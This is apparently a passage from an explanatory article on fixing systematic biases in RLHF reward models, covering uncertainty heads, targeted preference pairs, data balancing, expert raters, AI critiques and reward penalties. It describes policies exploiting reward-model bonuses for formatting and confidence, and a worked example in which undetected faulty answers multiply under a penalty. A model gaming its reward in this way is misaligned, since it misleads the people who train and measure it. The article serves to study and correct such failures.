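Reward models trained with this penalty and high-quality data beat the best other 8-billion-parameter models by more than 5% on complex preference tasks. In policy training, answers became 40% shorter and the win rate on a chat benchmark rose by 7%. A team can use the penalty without estimating the flip rate. But the penalty doesn't change which answer is labelled as better, so the reward model can still give a modest, consistent bonus for headings.

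Another approach is to have the reward model estimate its own uncertainty. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives one network several scoring heads, each of which predicts a score and its uncertainty. Policy training then uses a weighted mix of the most confident head's score and the lowest score from any head. If the first is 2 and the second is −1, equal weights give a reward of 0.5, so the policy gains less from answers on which the heads disagree. The drawback is that a good but unusual answer also loses reward. The heads learn from the same labels, so they will probably agree even where the raters share a bias.

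### New pairs aimed at a known fault

Correcting a systematic error in a reward model requires labels that don't contain that error. The clearest success is Nie and colleagues' work on English answers to Hindi prompts. They added preference pairs and changed the policy's own training data, which nearly eliminated wrong-language answers on a hard test and cut unrequested English translations from 64.4% to 1.1%.

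This fault was unusually easy to repair because a program can detect the language of an answer, and raters who read Hindi can see the mistake at once. A bias towards confident answers is harder to repair because the raters who label the new pairs may share it.

New pairs also have to be numerous or pointed enough. Suppose the existing labels have taught a bonus of 0.8 for headings, which means that an answer with headings wins 69% of pairs that are otherwise equal. The bonus then depends on what the team adds:

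| New pairs for every existing pair | How raters label the new pairs | Bonus for headings afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 0.80 |
| 1 | Evenly split | 0.38 |
| 9 | Evenly split | 0.08 |
| 1 | Plain answer wins 69% | 0 |

Pairs that favour the plain answer are more efficient than neutral pairs because they cancel the bonus for headings rather than only diluting it, but they are easier to overdo. If every new pair sets a correct plain answer against a wrong one with headings, the reward model may learn to penalise headings instead of factual errors. The new data should therefore also include pairs in which the correct answer has the headings.

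### Balancing surface features

A team can also change its existing data so that a surface feature no longer predicts the label. Meta filters the pairs it generates for annotators by differences in length and emoji count, to stop the reward model from relying on either.

Balancing can require discarding many pairs. In the Skywork data, raters chose the answer with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had a list. Out of 1,000 such pairs, lists would win 655 and lose 345, so a team would have to discard 310 wins, almost a third of the pairs, to equalise them. If some of those lists made the answer clearer, balancing would also remove evidence that lists can help.

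The team also has to identify the features to correct for first. A balanced dataset can still contain a bias towards confidence if nobody measured confidence. Penalising one feature can also increase another. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, the answers became more confident.

### Asking better-informed raters

Experts can help when the original raters lacked knowledge. In the evaluation by Yan and colleagues, ordinary annotators' scores were consistent with domain experts' about 70% of the time, compared with about 64% for a group of AI annotators. Replacing people with a language model would therefore have moved the labels further from the experts' judgement. These figures come from one company's tasks and one generation of models, and some of the disagreement may be about taste.

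Experts are too expensive to re-rate everything, so the choice of pairs matters. The influence-function search by Min and colleagues found as many wrong labels in 100 pairs as random selection would have in about 360. Experts also share tastes. A panel of doctors, for example, may prefer a technical answer that a patient can't follow.

A cheaper option is to give ordinary raters an AI critique, a short text in which a language model points out possible faults in an answer. Checking a specific claim is easier than searching a long answer for mistakes. A rater who knows little about Australia may not question the claim that Sydney is its capital, but can look it up in seconds if a critique marks it as wrong. The team doesn't need to know the fault in advance, but raters need the time and sources to check.

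Critiques also introduce errors, because a critic can miss a real fault or invent one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs contain a hidden factual error that makes the wrong answer look better. Raters working alone spot 30 of these and mislabel the other 70. A critic flags 70 of the 100 faulty answers but raises false alarms on 90 of the other 900 pairs. Raters accept 90% of the true warnings and still spot 30% of the faults the critic missed.

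| False alarms that raters accept | Hidden faults missed | New wrong labels | Total wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No critiques | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 20% | 28 | 18 | 46 |
| 60% | 28 | 54 | 82 |

With these invented numbers, the benefit depends at least as much on the raters' scepticism as on the critic. We can't assume raters will be sceptical, since participants in Wu's experiment praised answers they had never chosen. The critic's mistakes may also be systematic. If it criticises plain answers more than polished ones, every rater who trusts it will be biased in the same direction, and comparing raters with each other won't reveal the bias.

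A team can test this by inserting false critiques into a few pairs with known answers and counting how many raters accept them. It also needs some raters who see no critiques, so that it can tell whether the critiques shifted the other raters' choices.

### Getting lost feedback into training

The most direct repair for a lost downvote is to pair the bad answer with a corrected one. This takes more work than recording the vote, because someone has to know the right answer and check the correction. As with test pairs, the correction should fix the fault and change nothing else.

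In Meta's annotation, raters deliberately challenge a character, tag replies that break its description, and write a better reply when both candidates fail. Nie and colleagues credit this process with reducing violations from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth, as measured by an LLM judge. On a broader set of conversations, violations fell from about 27% in the first version to 16% in the fifteenth, so the improvement seems smaller outside the kind of chat where raters made corrections.

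Retraining the reward model sooner helps when the data contains good pairs it hasn't yet trained on. Across Meta's successive reward models, accuracy on all the comparisons collected by the end of December 2024 rose from 65.2% to 74.6% for static comparisons and from 57.3% to 65.0% for interactive ones, partly because the later models had trained on more of those comparisons. Each round required training a reward model that started from a 70-billion-parameter language model, and the corrections reach users only after another round of policy training. Meta also kept its annotation guidelines stable, because batches labelled under different rules could have contradicted each other. Faster retraining leaves less time for checks, so new systematic errors also reach the policy sooner.

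If a fault is urgent and a program can detect it, the team can act on it outside the reward model. Meta penalized long replies and used a program to remove stock phrases from training data. The program also repaired formatting, after the team found that 37% of the model's Markdown was broken. OpenAI's removal of the goblin reward and the correction for sycophancy by Shapira and colleagues also change the reward instead of the labels.

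A penalty has to be larger than any bonus the reward model already gives the fault. If that bonus is 0.8 and β is 1, cutting the odds of the fault to a tenth of their starting value requires a penalty of 0.8 + ln 10, or about 3.1.

That calculation assumes a perfect detector. Suppose 2% of the starting model's answers have the fault and the detector misses one in ten of them:

| Answers | Before training | After training |
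| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty and detected | 1.80% | 0.18% |
| Faulty and missed | 0.20% | 0.45% |
| All faulty answers | 2.00% | 0.63% |

The fault becomes about two-thirds rarer, but the versions that the detector misses become more than twice as common, because they still receive the bonus. The detector overstates the improvement, showing a 90% fall, so the team needs a second way to measure the fault, such as having people read a random sample of answers.

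A filter on finished answers avoids this side effect because it doesn't train the policy. It can block a faulty answer and have the model generate another, which makes it the quickest repair to introduce. Every blocked answer requires extra computing, and the filter blocks some good answers by mistake. The policy is still as likely to produce the fault, so the filter has to stay in place for as long as that model is in use.
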